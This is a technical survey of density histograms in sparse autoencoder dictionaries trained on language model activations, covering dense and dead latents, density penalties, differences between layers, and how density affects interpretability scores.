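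**Context-binding** latents fire on long stretches of text, and what they respond to changes from one document to the next. In one document, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair works like a register that tracks which idea is active.

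Sun and colleagues tested this by steering. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens, removed the pair's direction from the activations, and then added one latent's direction at twice its usual strength while the model wrote a continuation. Another language model judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering usually moved the continuation towards the idea that the latent had marked in that text. When the judge compared the continuations with passages from other texts, it answered "unclear" 53–80% of the time, up from 2–5% with passages from the same text. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out the alternative that each latent stands for one fixed property too abstract to name.

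**Nullspace.** The language model multiplies its last activation vector by a matrix to get scores for the possible next tokens. Some directions in the activation space barely affect these scores. In the layer 25 dictionary, only 0.4% of latents are strongly aligned with the ten directions that affect the scores least, but three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents in the dictionary.

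These latents can still affect predictions, because the model rescales the vector to a standard length before the multiplication. A large component in an ignored direction takes up part of that length, so the other components shrink. This makes the scores more even and the predictions less certain. Removing one pair's component made predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. Other latents in this class had almost no such effect, so their function is unknown.

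**Alphabet.** Layer 25 has 114 latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, and 21 of them are dense. One has a density of 16%, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most strongly begin with R. Others are much narrower. For example, one for tokens that begin with "br" has a density of 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the mixture of broad and narrow latents to feature splitting.

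The meaningful-word test measures how well a token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires. Being a meaningful word and firing are both yes-or-no variables, so the AUC is the average of the share of meaningful words among tokens where the latent fires and the share of other tokens among those where it doesn't. Many dense latents in early layers reach an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for chance. No single part of speech did as well, but nouns and proper nouns combined did.

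Sun and colleagues found only one pair of dense latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction with the most variance. The other dense latents had little of their length in the space spanned by the top five components.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their classes explain less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. A latent can also belong to a class without having a clear meaning, since the tests for the nullspace and PCA classes are purely geometric, and the PCA latents are generally not interpretable at first sight. The cut-offs are rough, and some latents meet the criteria for two classes. The title's claim that dense latents "are features, not bugs" is therefore well supported for position and alphabet latents, plausible for context-binding latents, and unresolved for the majority.

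### Penalising high density

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, had meanwhile proposed training dense latents away. The ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the densities, so it doesn't matter to the penalty whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly. In 2025 the team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. In the notation used here, the penalty has the form

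$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\left(1 + \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right),$$

where the researcher chooses $\rho_0$, the density at which the additional term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$, a latent with a density of 0.001 costs 1% more than under the L0 penalty, while one with a density of 0.4 costs five times as much.

They kept the ordinary term because a penalty on only the squared densities would be almost zero for very rare latents and large for very dense ones. For a fixed mean density, it would amount to minimising the variance of the densities, so the histogram would bunch up around the mean.

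The team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and had no noticeable effect on the rest of the histogram. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU loss, but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. The decline was smaller than Rajamanoharan and colleagues had feared in 2024, when they thought it plausible that no autoencoder without dense latents could do much better than a Gated one, in which case removing them would have eliminated JumpReLU's advantage. Automated interpretability scores were about the same or better when the average gave more weight to frequent latents.

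Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the change was an improvement. Dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had managed to interpret. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are no easier to understand, which they called "sweeping the problem under the rug".

The formula shows why this is a real danger. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$, one latent with a density of 0.4 adds $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ to the penalty, in units of $\lambda$. Four latents that divide its firings equally add $4 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$. Splitting therefore reduces the penalty by 60% even if it doesn't improve the reconstruction, but doesn't change the L0 penalty. The unchanged histogram is weak evidence against splitting, because if 78 dense latents each became five, the 390 new ones would make up 0.3% of the dictionary and would be almost invisible. Smith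 and colleagues note that Gated autoencoders might be splitting dense latents too, which would fit their larger numbers of latents above the 1% cut-off.

A reader of the proposal made a similar objection. Frequent latents could be the basis directions of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, in which case splitting them would make the dictionary match the model's features less well, even if interpretability scores rose. The reader also asked why the spread of densities should matter, since ordinary sparsity penalties have some justification in that they relate to how short a description of the activations can be. Members of the team agreed that such splitting was quite plausible and said they had released the penalty as an idea for others to build on. One of them added that ad hoc training methods often work well as long as the evaluation measures what people care about, but the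 reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

Sun and colleagues agree with the objection and think their results cast doubt on such penalties. They would prefer methods that can represent dense subspaces as such, for example by reserving part of the autoencoder for them.

Gemma Scope 2 nevertheless uses a modified version of this penalty as its secondary penalty. McDougall and colleagues found that an aggressive setting removed every latent with a density above 10%. They didn't compare these dictionaries with otherwise identical ones that lack the penalty, so their evaluation doesn't show where the information from the missing latents went. Researchers who use Gemma Scope 2 to study how Gemma 3 tracks position or controls the confidence of its predictions will probably find the relevant information spread over several latents or missing from the reconstruction.

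### Dense latents and dictionary size

As a dictionary grows, most of the density histogram shifts toward lower values, but dense latents seem to stay where they are. Gao and colleagues found that the same position, first-token and repetition latents were the densest in GPT-2 small at every dictionary size they examined. Sun and colleagues varied dictionary size for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that the latents aligned with the leading direction neither disappeared nor became much more numerous. Changing L0 made no significant difference either.

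One reason may be that adding more of these latents would help little. A single pair already covers a line completely. Extra latents could help only by representing combinations of the line with other features, such as "late in the context and in a legal document". A continuous variable present on every token would need a great many such combinations.

If the number of dense latents stays roughly constant, their share of the dictionary falls in inverse proportion to its size. Published figures are compatible with this. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384. The dictionaries of Rajamanoharan and colleagues are eight times as large and have at most 78 dense latents, a similar count but a share at least ten times lower. The comparison is loose, because the language models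 differ and the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has more dense latents than most, but it does show that a count is more informative than a percentage.

The number of dense latents could change with dictionary size for two reasons. Because the densities sum to $L_0$, there must be fewer than $L_0/0.1$ dense latents at any dictionary size, so a larger dictionary could have more of them if $L_0$ rises along with $n$. Feature splitting could instead reduce the number. A dense latent for the letter B could be replaced by latents for "ba", "be" and "br", each with a density below the cut-off. Position has no such natural subdivisions, so wide dictionaries may have fewer dense alphabet latents but keep their position latents. None of these studies reports the number of dense latents over a range of dictionary sizes at a fixed $L_0$, which would settle the matter.

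## Differences between layers of the model

Density histograms also differ between layers of the same language model, even when the dictionaries are the same size. Some differences come from the activations, and others come from training settings that are the same at every layer but have different effects at different depths.

### Twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives figures for every layer of one model. Each of the twelve autoencoders has 24,576 latents, and Bloom trained them all on 300 million tokens with the same L1 coefficient. In the table below, the mean density is L0 divided by 24,576. The average activation is the L1 loss Bloom lists (the sum of the activations on a token) divided by L0.

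| Layer | Live latents | L0 | Log10 of mean density | Average activation of an active latent | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 12.2 | −3.30 | 0.4 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 14.7 | −3.22 | 2.8 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 18.8 | −3.12 | 2.8 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 25.8 | −2.98 | 2.9 | 97.0% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 33.1 | −2.87 | 2.7 | 95.8% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 43.6 | −2.75 | 2.5 | 94.9% |
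| 6 | 100% | 49.7 | −2.69 | 2.7 | 93.9% |
| 7 | 100% | 57.3 | −2.63 | 2.4 | 93.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 65.5 | −2.57 | 2.6 | 92.6% |
| 9 | 100% | 71.1 | −2.54 | 2.8 | 92.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 53.8 | −2.66 | 4.0 | 91.1% |
| 11 | 100% | 59.2 | −2.62 | 4.6 | 93.3% |

Between layer 0 and layer 9, the mean density rises from 0.05% to 0.29%. This is a rightward shift of 0.76 on the logarithmic axis, larger than the leftward shift from quadrupling the dictionary size at constant L0. The shift is due entirely to the increase in L0, because the dictionary size is the same at every layer. Counting only live latents reduces the shift to 0.67, since a fifth of the latents at layer 0 are dead.

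In the companion report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom describes a right-hand peak that grows with each layer and suggests that later layers may contain more features. If so, they would need larger dictionaries. Bloom also saw no dense latents after layer 5.

A programming error complicates the figures for live latents. Bloom used ghost gradients to revive dead latents, but the code applied a ReLU before the exponential function. A dead latent has a negative input, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the exponential outputs 1 whatever the encoder's weights are, and the encoder got no gradient from the method. In follow-up tests, Bloom found that a corrected version left fewer dead latents, and that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because their dictionaries were about half the size of the earlier ones. The error affected all twelve layers, so it can't by itself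 explain why only the early ones have many dead latents, though the difference might have been smaller with working code.

### The same L1 coefficient has a weaker effect in later layers

Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that the comparison has a confound. Activation vectors in GPT-2 small get longer with depth, and this changes the balance between the two terms of the training loss. If every activation vector is $c$ times as long, and the reconstruction and latent activations grow in proportion, the loss becomes

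$$\|cx-c\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|cz\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\right).$$

The factor $c^2$ doesn't change the best solution, so the autoencoder trains as if the sparsity coefficient were $\lambda/c$. Doubling the length of the activations therefore halves the effective coefficient.

Suppose a single latent with a unit-length decoder vector reconstructs a feature of strength $a$ on its own. If its activation is $z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$ if this is positive and at zero otherwise. The latent therefore activates only when the feature is stronger than $\lambda/2$. This threshold is the same at every layer, but features get stronger with depth, so more of them exceed it. As a result, L0 rises and fewer latents lack a feature strong enough to activate them.

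The average activations in the table fit this explanation. From layer 1 to layer 9, they stay between 2.4 and 2.9 while L0 grows almost fivefold. This could happen if features already above the threshold became stronger while weaker ones kept crossing it. L0 is lowest at layer 0, where activations are smallest and the penalty is therefore relatively strongest.

Weaker sparsity pressure doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because stretching the activations changes how an autoencoder trades accuracy against sparsity but shouldn't make both worse. The layer 9 dictionary uses nearly six times as many latents per token as the layer 0 dictionary, yet it leaves 7.9% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.8%. The language model's loss is about 3.3 with the original activations, 3.32 with the layer 0 reconstruction and 3.45 with the layer 9 one. The layer 9 activations therefore seem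 harder to describe with a small number of directions. One plausible reason is that early layers mostly represent the current token, while later ones have added information from the context.

Two other observations are also the opposite of what the confound would produce. L0 falls from 71 to 54 between layers 9 and 10, although longer activations should have raised it further. The dense latents disappear after layer 5, even though in Bloom's experience a weaker penalty encourages them. But dense latents can occur in later layers, since Gao and colleagues found some with densities of 20% to 40% at layer 8 of the same model. Their TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty to discourage frequent, strong firing.

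### Comparisons with L0 fixed

TopK autoencoders also avoid the confound, because they have no sparsity penalty whose effect could depend on the length of the activations. He et al. plotted density histograms for layers 7, 15 and 23 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled the activations at each layer to the same average length and set $k$ to 50 throughout. The smaller dictionaries therefore all have a mean density of 0.15%, so a shift like the one in Bloom's series is impossible.

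The histograms can still differ in shape. Under the Gaussian assumption used earlier, the peak lies $1.15\,s^2$ below the logarithm of the mean density, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log densities. If $s$ were 0.6 at one layer and 0.8 at another, the peaks would be 0.32 apart even though the means were equal. Silent latents have a smaller effect. If 20% of a dictionary never fired, the logarithm of the mean density over the remaining latents would be only 0.10 higher. He and colleagues describe how their histograms change with width but not whether they change with depth, and they give no separate targets for silent or dense latents at different layers.

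McDougall and colleagues had the same problem with unequal lengths in Gemma 3, where typical activation lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers and other recording sites. With a fixed L1 coefficient, a tenfold difference in length would mean a tenfold difference in sparsity pressure. They divide the activations at each site by a constant to bring them to a common scale, and they penalise L0 for departing from a target $L_0^\star$:

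$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(L_0-L_0^\star\right)^2.$$

This pulls every layer's L0 towards the same value from above and below. The additional penalty on dense latents removes one way layers could differ.

Fixing L0 can also hide a real difference between layers. If a typical token involves 40 features at one layer and 80 at another, an autoencoder with $k=50$ has to omit at least 30 of the 80, unless some latents cover several features. The mean density is the same at both layers, and the difference appears in the reconstruction error instead. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents autoencoders for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, finds that the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy varies between layers. Comparing how many latents different layers need therefore requires matching reconstruction quality and letting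 L0 vary.

### Dead latents at different depths

Autoencoders trained on early layers need not have a large share of dead latents. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents TopK autoencoders for all layers of seven Qwen models, with two dictionaries per layer and 544 in total. Almost all of these autoencoders finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. The team used the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues and discarded activation vectors of extreme length, which often belonged to the first token of a text.

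Without an auxiliary loss, large differences between layers reappear. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on three layers of Qwen3-8B, with an average of 80 active latents per token. It compared an ordinary encoder with one that depends less on the length of the activation vector. The last column gives the mean density of the live latents under the ordinary encoder, calculated from the share of dead latents.

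| Layer | Dead, ordinary encoder | Dead, new encoder | Log10 of mean density, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | −1.90 |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | −1.55 |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | −1.65 |

Dictionary size and L0 are the same in every row, but the live latents at layer 18 fire more than twice as often on average as those at layer 9. A histogram that leaves out dead latents would show a shift of 0.36 that comes entirely from the difference in the number of dead latents. The share of dead latents is highest at the middle of the three layers, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with depth.

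Naihin and Stambler attribute many of the deaths to differences in length between tokens within a layer. For an encoder vector $w_i$ of length one, the usual dot product is the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Long activation vectors therefore produce large inputs even for latents that match them poorly. In BatchTopK, these inputs can take places from better-matching latents on other tokens, and latents that never win a place don't learn. The new encoder replaces the dot product with

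$$e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,w_i),$$

where training chooses $a$ and $b$ (the formula leaves out the shared offset and the latent's bias). With $a=1$ this is the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and with $a=0$ the length has no effect. In a larger dictionary at layer 18, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own, the exponents averaged about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

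In Gemma 2 2B, the change removed the differences between layers. The ordinary encoder left 54% to 69% of latents dead at layers 7, 13 and 19, while the new one left at most 0.1%. In Qwen3-8B, the change reduced the share of dead latents at every layer, but by very different amounts, so the gap between the best and worst layers widened. Token length is therefore only part of the explanation in that model. With the auxiliary loss and more training, both encoders left almost no latents dead at layer 18, even in a dictionary four times as large.

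The geometry of the activations can also differ between layers. In layers with a large mean offset, such as the early layers of the protein model ESM3, the density histogram before training has latents at both extremes and few in between. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that the first layers of ESM3 and three other protein and vision models concentrate their variance in a few directions, while the middle layers don't. Centring doesn't correct this concentration, so a method that keeps latents alive in the middle of a model may fail near its input.

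A mean offset is unlikely to explain the dead latents in the early layers of Bloom's series, because Bloom initialised the shared offset at the geometric median of the activations, which has much the same effect as centring them.

### Dense latents at different depths

The most detailed results on density and depth concern dense latents. Sun and colleagues counted them in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%:

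- In layers 0 to 4, the share of latents above the 5% and 10% cut-offs spikes at some layers. Most of the additional latents respond to parts of speech. There are no such spikes at 20% and 30%.
- In layers 5 to 23, the share is remarkably stable at every cut-off.
- In layers 24 and 25, it rises.

The early spikes are missing at the higher cut-offs, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in training rather than to differences in what the layers represent.

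Dense latents can represent different things at different layers even if their number is stable. To check this, Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the latents with densities above 20% at each layer and measured the principal angles between the subspaces for each pair of layers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$. A median angle near 0° means that the subspaces largely overlap, and one near 90° means that they have little in common.

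Most layers fall into three groups based on the angles: 0 to 4, 10 to 22, and the last few. Layers within each of the first two groups have similar dense subspaces, while the dense subspaces of the last few layers differ strongly from those of all earlier layers. With a cut-off of 10% instead of 20%, the same groups appear but the overlap is weaker. As a control, Sun and colleagues used 100 random non-dense latents per layer, and the median angles were close to 90° for all pairs of layers.

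Neighbouring layers should overlap to some extent, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. But if the dense subspace changed at a steady rate, similarity would decline gradually with distance, without distinct groups. The subspace changes between layers 4 and 10 even though the number of dense latents stays almost constant. This change roughly coincides with a change in the kinds of latent, since those that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent only before layer 10.

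Differences in L0 between the layers' dictionaries could affect the counts. Sun and colleagues took the densities from Neuronpedia, whose demonstration dictionary for layer 20 has an L0 of 71, according to *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, Google's model card for these autoencoders. According to the same card, the standard dictionary at each layer is the one with an L0 closest to 100. Hugging Face's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* file list includes layer 2 dictionaries of this width with L0 values of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304, so the standard one has an L0 of about 141.

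If Sun and colleagues used these two dictionaries, the mean density at layer 2 was twice that at layer 20, a difference of 0.30 on the logarithmic axis. Doubling a latent's density from 6% to 12% would make it dense without changing what it represents. Higher densities might therefore contribute to the spikes in the early layers, but they should also push some latents above 20%, where there was no spike. Counting latents in dictionaries with equal L0 would show how much of the early-layer pattern remains.

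The rise at the end of the model is harder to attribute to L0, because new kinds of dense latent appear there. Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer, where they and the nullspace latents make up a large share of the dense latents. Both kinds are related to how the model turns its final activations into a prediction, which may explain why they appear at this depth.

The last layer is also an exception in Llama-3.1-8B. When He and colleagues applied their residual-stream dictionaries to the chat version of the model, L0 rose or predictions worsened significantly only with the last layer's dictionaries.

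## What density says about interpretability

Measuring a latent's density only requires counting how often it activates, but judging whether the latent is interpretable requires a person or a language model. Density could substitute for that judgment if uninterpretable latents reliably had very low or very high densities. Many researchers distrust latents at these extremes, but the usual interpretability tests also work worst there, so a poor score may be due to the test as much as to the latent.

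People can rate latents by hand. Bricken and colleagues used a 14-point rubric to score whether a latent's strongest activations fit one interpretation, whether that interpretation is specific, and whether it fits the tokens that the latent makes more likely. In automated scoring, a language model takes texts on which the latent fires and writes a short explanation. A model given only the explanation then predicts the latent's activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

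### Ratings of dense latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate latents from 81 autoencoders. These covered three designs (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU), three layers of Gemma 2 9B, three recording sites per layer, and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Each rater saw one latent from every autoencoder, in random order, with examples from its full range of activations. The rater judged whether the latent mostly responded to a single thing, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The 405 ratings were distributed similarly for all three designs.

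The similar average ratings don't show that dense latents are as interpretable as others, because the study doesn't split its ratings by density and its sample was too small to do so. If fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense in each of the 81 dictionaries, a random sample of 405 would contain fewer than 0.25 dense latents on average, and the chance that the raters saw even one is at most 22%. The automated part of the study scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, which at the same rate would include fewer than one dense latent per autoencoder on average. The average ratings could therefore be similar even if every dense latent were uninterpretable. The paper says that dense JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable and that their interpretability improves as L0 falls, but its ratings don't test either claim.

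A 2024 research update from Anthropic examined dense latents directly but informally. In a TopK dictionary with $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents with $k = 20$, the team concluded that the densest latents were not pathological. These findings may differ partly because the latents differed in density. In the team's comparison of designs, 261 latents fired on more than 1% of tokens at $k = 50$ and only 54 did at $k = 20$, so the densest latents of a very sparse dictionary may mostly fire on less than 10% of tokens.

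The most direct evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, who plotted automated interpretability scores against density for their dictionaries of 131,000 latents. At every L0, the average score fell as density rose, although some frequent latents still scored well in the dictionaries trained with a penalty on high density.

### Hard to explain or meaningless

A low score shows that a model or person couldn't predict the latent's activations from an explanation based on examples. This can happen even if the latent has a clear meaning, such as the distance from the start of a paragraph. The activating examples for that latent have no words or topic in common, and short excerpts may not include the start of the paragraph. Sun and colleagues identified such latents by correlating them with position, which requires guessing the right variable beforehand. Their context-binding latents are even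 harder to explain from examples, because what they respond to changes from one document to the next.

The automated test is also harder for dense latents. In Smith and colleagues' version, a model reads a set of sequences and estimates the highest activation in each. For a rare latent, much of the task is to tell sequences where it fires from sequences where it doesn't. A latent that fires independently on 40% of tokens has about a 0.004% chance of not firing in a 20-token sequence. Nearly every sequence therefore activates it, so the model has to rank them by activation strength. This difference could explain part of the decline in scores as density increases.

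Interpretability ratings also depend on which examples raters see. Gao and colleagues' first-position latent has a clear meaning at its strongest activations, but about 19 of every 20 firings are weak and have no recognisable pattern. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would rate it higher than one who saw a random sample of firings. In a blind comparison of 100 latents, Anthropic showed raters only the upper activation ranges, because the lower ones would have revealed which design a latent came from. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed the full range, so latents with many weak, meaningless firings would probably have looked better in Anthropic's comparison than in theirs.

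This evidence does not show that dense latents generally have a hidden meaning. The classes that Sun and colleagues describe cover less than half of the dense latents they examined. Each of the others may mix several features, represent one direction of a larger subspace, or track something that nobody has thought to test, and failed attempts to explain it do not show which.

### Too few examples of rare latents

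At the low-density end of the histogram, it is hard to find enough examples. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude 2 up to 49 examples to write an explanation from and 60 different ones to test it on. At least 64 of the 109 come from the latent's activation ranges, so each of those requires a separate firing. Collecting 64 firings would take about 640 million tokens for a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$, but only about 64,000 for one with a density of $10^{-3}$.

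Researchers often leave rare latents out of interpretability scores. Smith and colleagues say their team's earlier work sampled uniformly from latents above a frequency cut-off because it lacked data on the rest. An average score that excludes the rarest latents can hide a large peak of uninterpretable latents at the low-density end, like the one in Nanda's dictionary.

Lowering the required number of examples, however, can make rare latents look more interpretable than they are. If a latent's ten known firings all come from two articles about the same court case, an explanation that mentions the case will seem perfect. But the latent may respond to legal language in general and have fired on those articles by chance, or it may respond to nothing recognisable.

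### Why realistic weights make the test worse

Even with enough examples, it is unclear how much weight each should get. A test set made mostly of activating examples doesn't resemble ordinary text, in which most latents hardly ever fire. Bricken and colleagues describe a correction called importance scoring. Tokens from randomly chosen examples get a weight of 1. Tokens from one of the latent's activation intervals get a weight of

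$$\rho_i \times q,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the latent's density and $q$ is the fraction of its firings that fall in that interval. For a latent with a density of $10^{-4}$ and an interval that contains a tenth of its firings, the weight is $10^{-5}$. A token from a random example then counts 100,000 times as much as one chosen to show the latent in action.

The correction is sound statistically but changes what the test rewards. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of a million tokens, and compare two explanations:

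| Explanation | Firings it predicts correctly | False alarms | Share of all tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good description that is slightly too broad | 100 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| "Never fires" | 0 | 0 | 99.99% |

The broad description is much more informative about the latent, but the empty one is right more often. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the broad description would be right 99.5% of the time and the empty one only half the time. Bricken and colleagues used correlations instead of accuracy, but they point out the same problem, that an explanation can score well by almost always predicting zero. Such scoring favours overly restrictive explanations and heavily penalises even a small rate of false alarms.

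With importance scoring, many latents scored close to zero, while the scores of the language model's own neurons changed less. Neurons were active on average on nearly half of the tokens in the random examples, so those examples also tested when a neuron fires. Realistic weights can therefore favour a frequent unit over a rare one for reasons unrelated to meaning. Scores for latents of very different densities are hard to compare whichever weights a researcher chooses.

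### Averages over latents and over firings

Importance scoring weights the tokens used to score a single latent. Researchers also have to decide how to combine the scores of different latents. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$, the usual average counts each latent once, while the average that Smith and colleagues recommend reporting alongside it counts each firing once:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{latents}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{firings}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i s_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}=\frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i s_i .$$

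The average score over firings is the score a reader should expect from a randomly chosen active latent on ordinary text. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 80, and 78 dense latents produce a fifth of all firings. If those dense latents score 0.1 on average and all the others score 0.7, the average over latents is 0.70 after rounding, but the average over firings is 0.58.

Smith and colleagues give a more extreme example, a hypothetical dictionary in which a small group of latents reconstructs the whole activation vector and every other latent detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens. If 1,000 uninterpretable latents each fire on half of all tokens, and 99,000 perfectly interpretable ones each fire on one token in 100,000, then 99% of latents are interpretable but they account for only 0.2% of firings.

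The choice of average also affected their comparison of real autoencoders. Averages over latents showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK autoencoders slightly ahead. Averages over firings fell as L0 rose for nearly all designs. With the penalty on high density, they rose again beyond a certain L0, and Smith and colleagues couldn't explain why. At low L0, Gated autoencoders seemed to have the best averages over firings.

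An interpretability score averaged over firings barely reflects rare latents. If half of the 131,072 latents had a density of $10^{-6}$, they would produce 0.07 firings per token, or less than 0.1% of the total. All of them could be meaningless without visibly changing the average. This is acceptable if the aim is to explain typical text, but not if a researcher is looking for a rare behaviour of the model. Reporting a score for each density range removes the need to choose a single average, provided that each range contains enough latents. Random samples contain too few dense latents, so researchers have to select them deliberately.

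### Latents that miss their own kind of text

Explanations and ratings mostly concern the text on which a latent fires. They can miss a different fault, which is that the latent stays silent on very similar text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for this fault in three steps:

1. Collect 15 short excerpts on which the latent fires, from a sample of 2 million tokens.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts with the same properties, without giving it an explanation of the latent.
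3. Compute the fraction of the new texts on which the latent fires, which is its sensitivity.

Leaving out the explanation matters because a vague one could lead the model to write unsuitable texts, and their failure to activate the latent would be wrongly attributed to the latent. To check the texts, people rated 62 that had failed to activate their latents. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating text. The failures are therefore mostly due to the latents.

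In a dictionary of about a million latents, the study found 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. Density did not help identify these low-sensitivity latents, because its correlation with sensitivity was only −0.06. Interpretability correlated somewhat more strongly with sensitivity, at 0.24.

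In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher when L0 was higher. Density does not explain the decline with width, which also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs.

Lower sensitivity reduces density, but far too little to explain how much the histogram shifts as dictionary size grows. If sensitivity falls from 0.93 to 0.86 and nothing else changes, log10 density drops by 0.03. At a fixed L0, a sixteenfold increase in dictionary size lowers the log10 of mean density by 1.20.

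These results describe only a selected part of each dictionary. A latent with a density of $10^{-6}$ fires about twice in 2 million tokens, so it can't supply 15 excerpts. The study also removed latents that often stopped firing when their text was shortened, which excluded 51% of those tested at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. Changing this cut-off didn't alter the trend, but the lack of correlation with density may not extend to very rare latents or those that depend on long contexts.

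### Which latents recur in another run

A latent that appears only with one random seed probably depends more on that training run than on the language model. *Position* measured how recurrence across seeds varies with density in TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M. It paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize the total similarity of their decoder vectors. The density ranges below come from its firing rates per million tokens.

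| Log10 density | Latents | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.0 to −5.6 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| −5.6 to −4.3 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| −4.3 to −2.9 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| −2.9 to −1.6 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| −1.6 to −0.2 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Similarity rises steadily with density, but the ranges overlap a lot. Even the rarest latents have similarities far above the chance level of about 0.15, which is typical for the best match among 16,384 random vectors in this model's 768 dimensions. Low density is therefore a reason to check whether a latent recurs, but not enough reason to discard it.

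Experiments on artificial data suggest why rare latents recur less across runs. *Position* divided the true features into groups of different frequency and found that the number of latents devoted to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. A group ten times as common as another got about 25 times as many latents. Groups with too few latents can't have all their features represented, and different runs can learn different latents for them.

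Latents that recur also tend to keep a similar meaning. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10, and the pairs with the most similar latents averaged 8.3, while those with the least similar averaged 1.7. But nobody could interpret the encoder direction shared by Nanda's ultralow density latents, even though it reappeared with a new seed.

The high similarity that *Position* reports for the densest latents seems to conflict with *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which found that the space spanned by dense latents recurs across runs without the individual latents recurring. The two results may concern different latents, since the top range in the table starts at a density of 2.7% and many of its 33 latents may not be dense. *Position* also ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counts a latent as recovered if its opposite appears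 in the other run.

### A healthy histogram from an uninformative dictionary

A dictionary can have a typical density histogram even if its directions are random. For any direction, setting the threshold so that only one token in 10,000 exceeds it gives a density of $10^{-4}$. Choosing thresholds this way to match the density of each latent in a well-trained dictionary would reproduce that dictionary's histogram and its L0.

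Other tests would identify such a dictionary, because its reconstructions would be poor and its feature explanations would probably score badly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored a randomly initialised JumpReLU autoencoder as a baseline, and its average score was clearly above zero but much lower than those of trained autoencoders.

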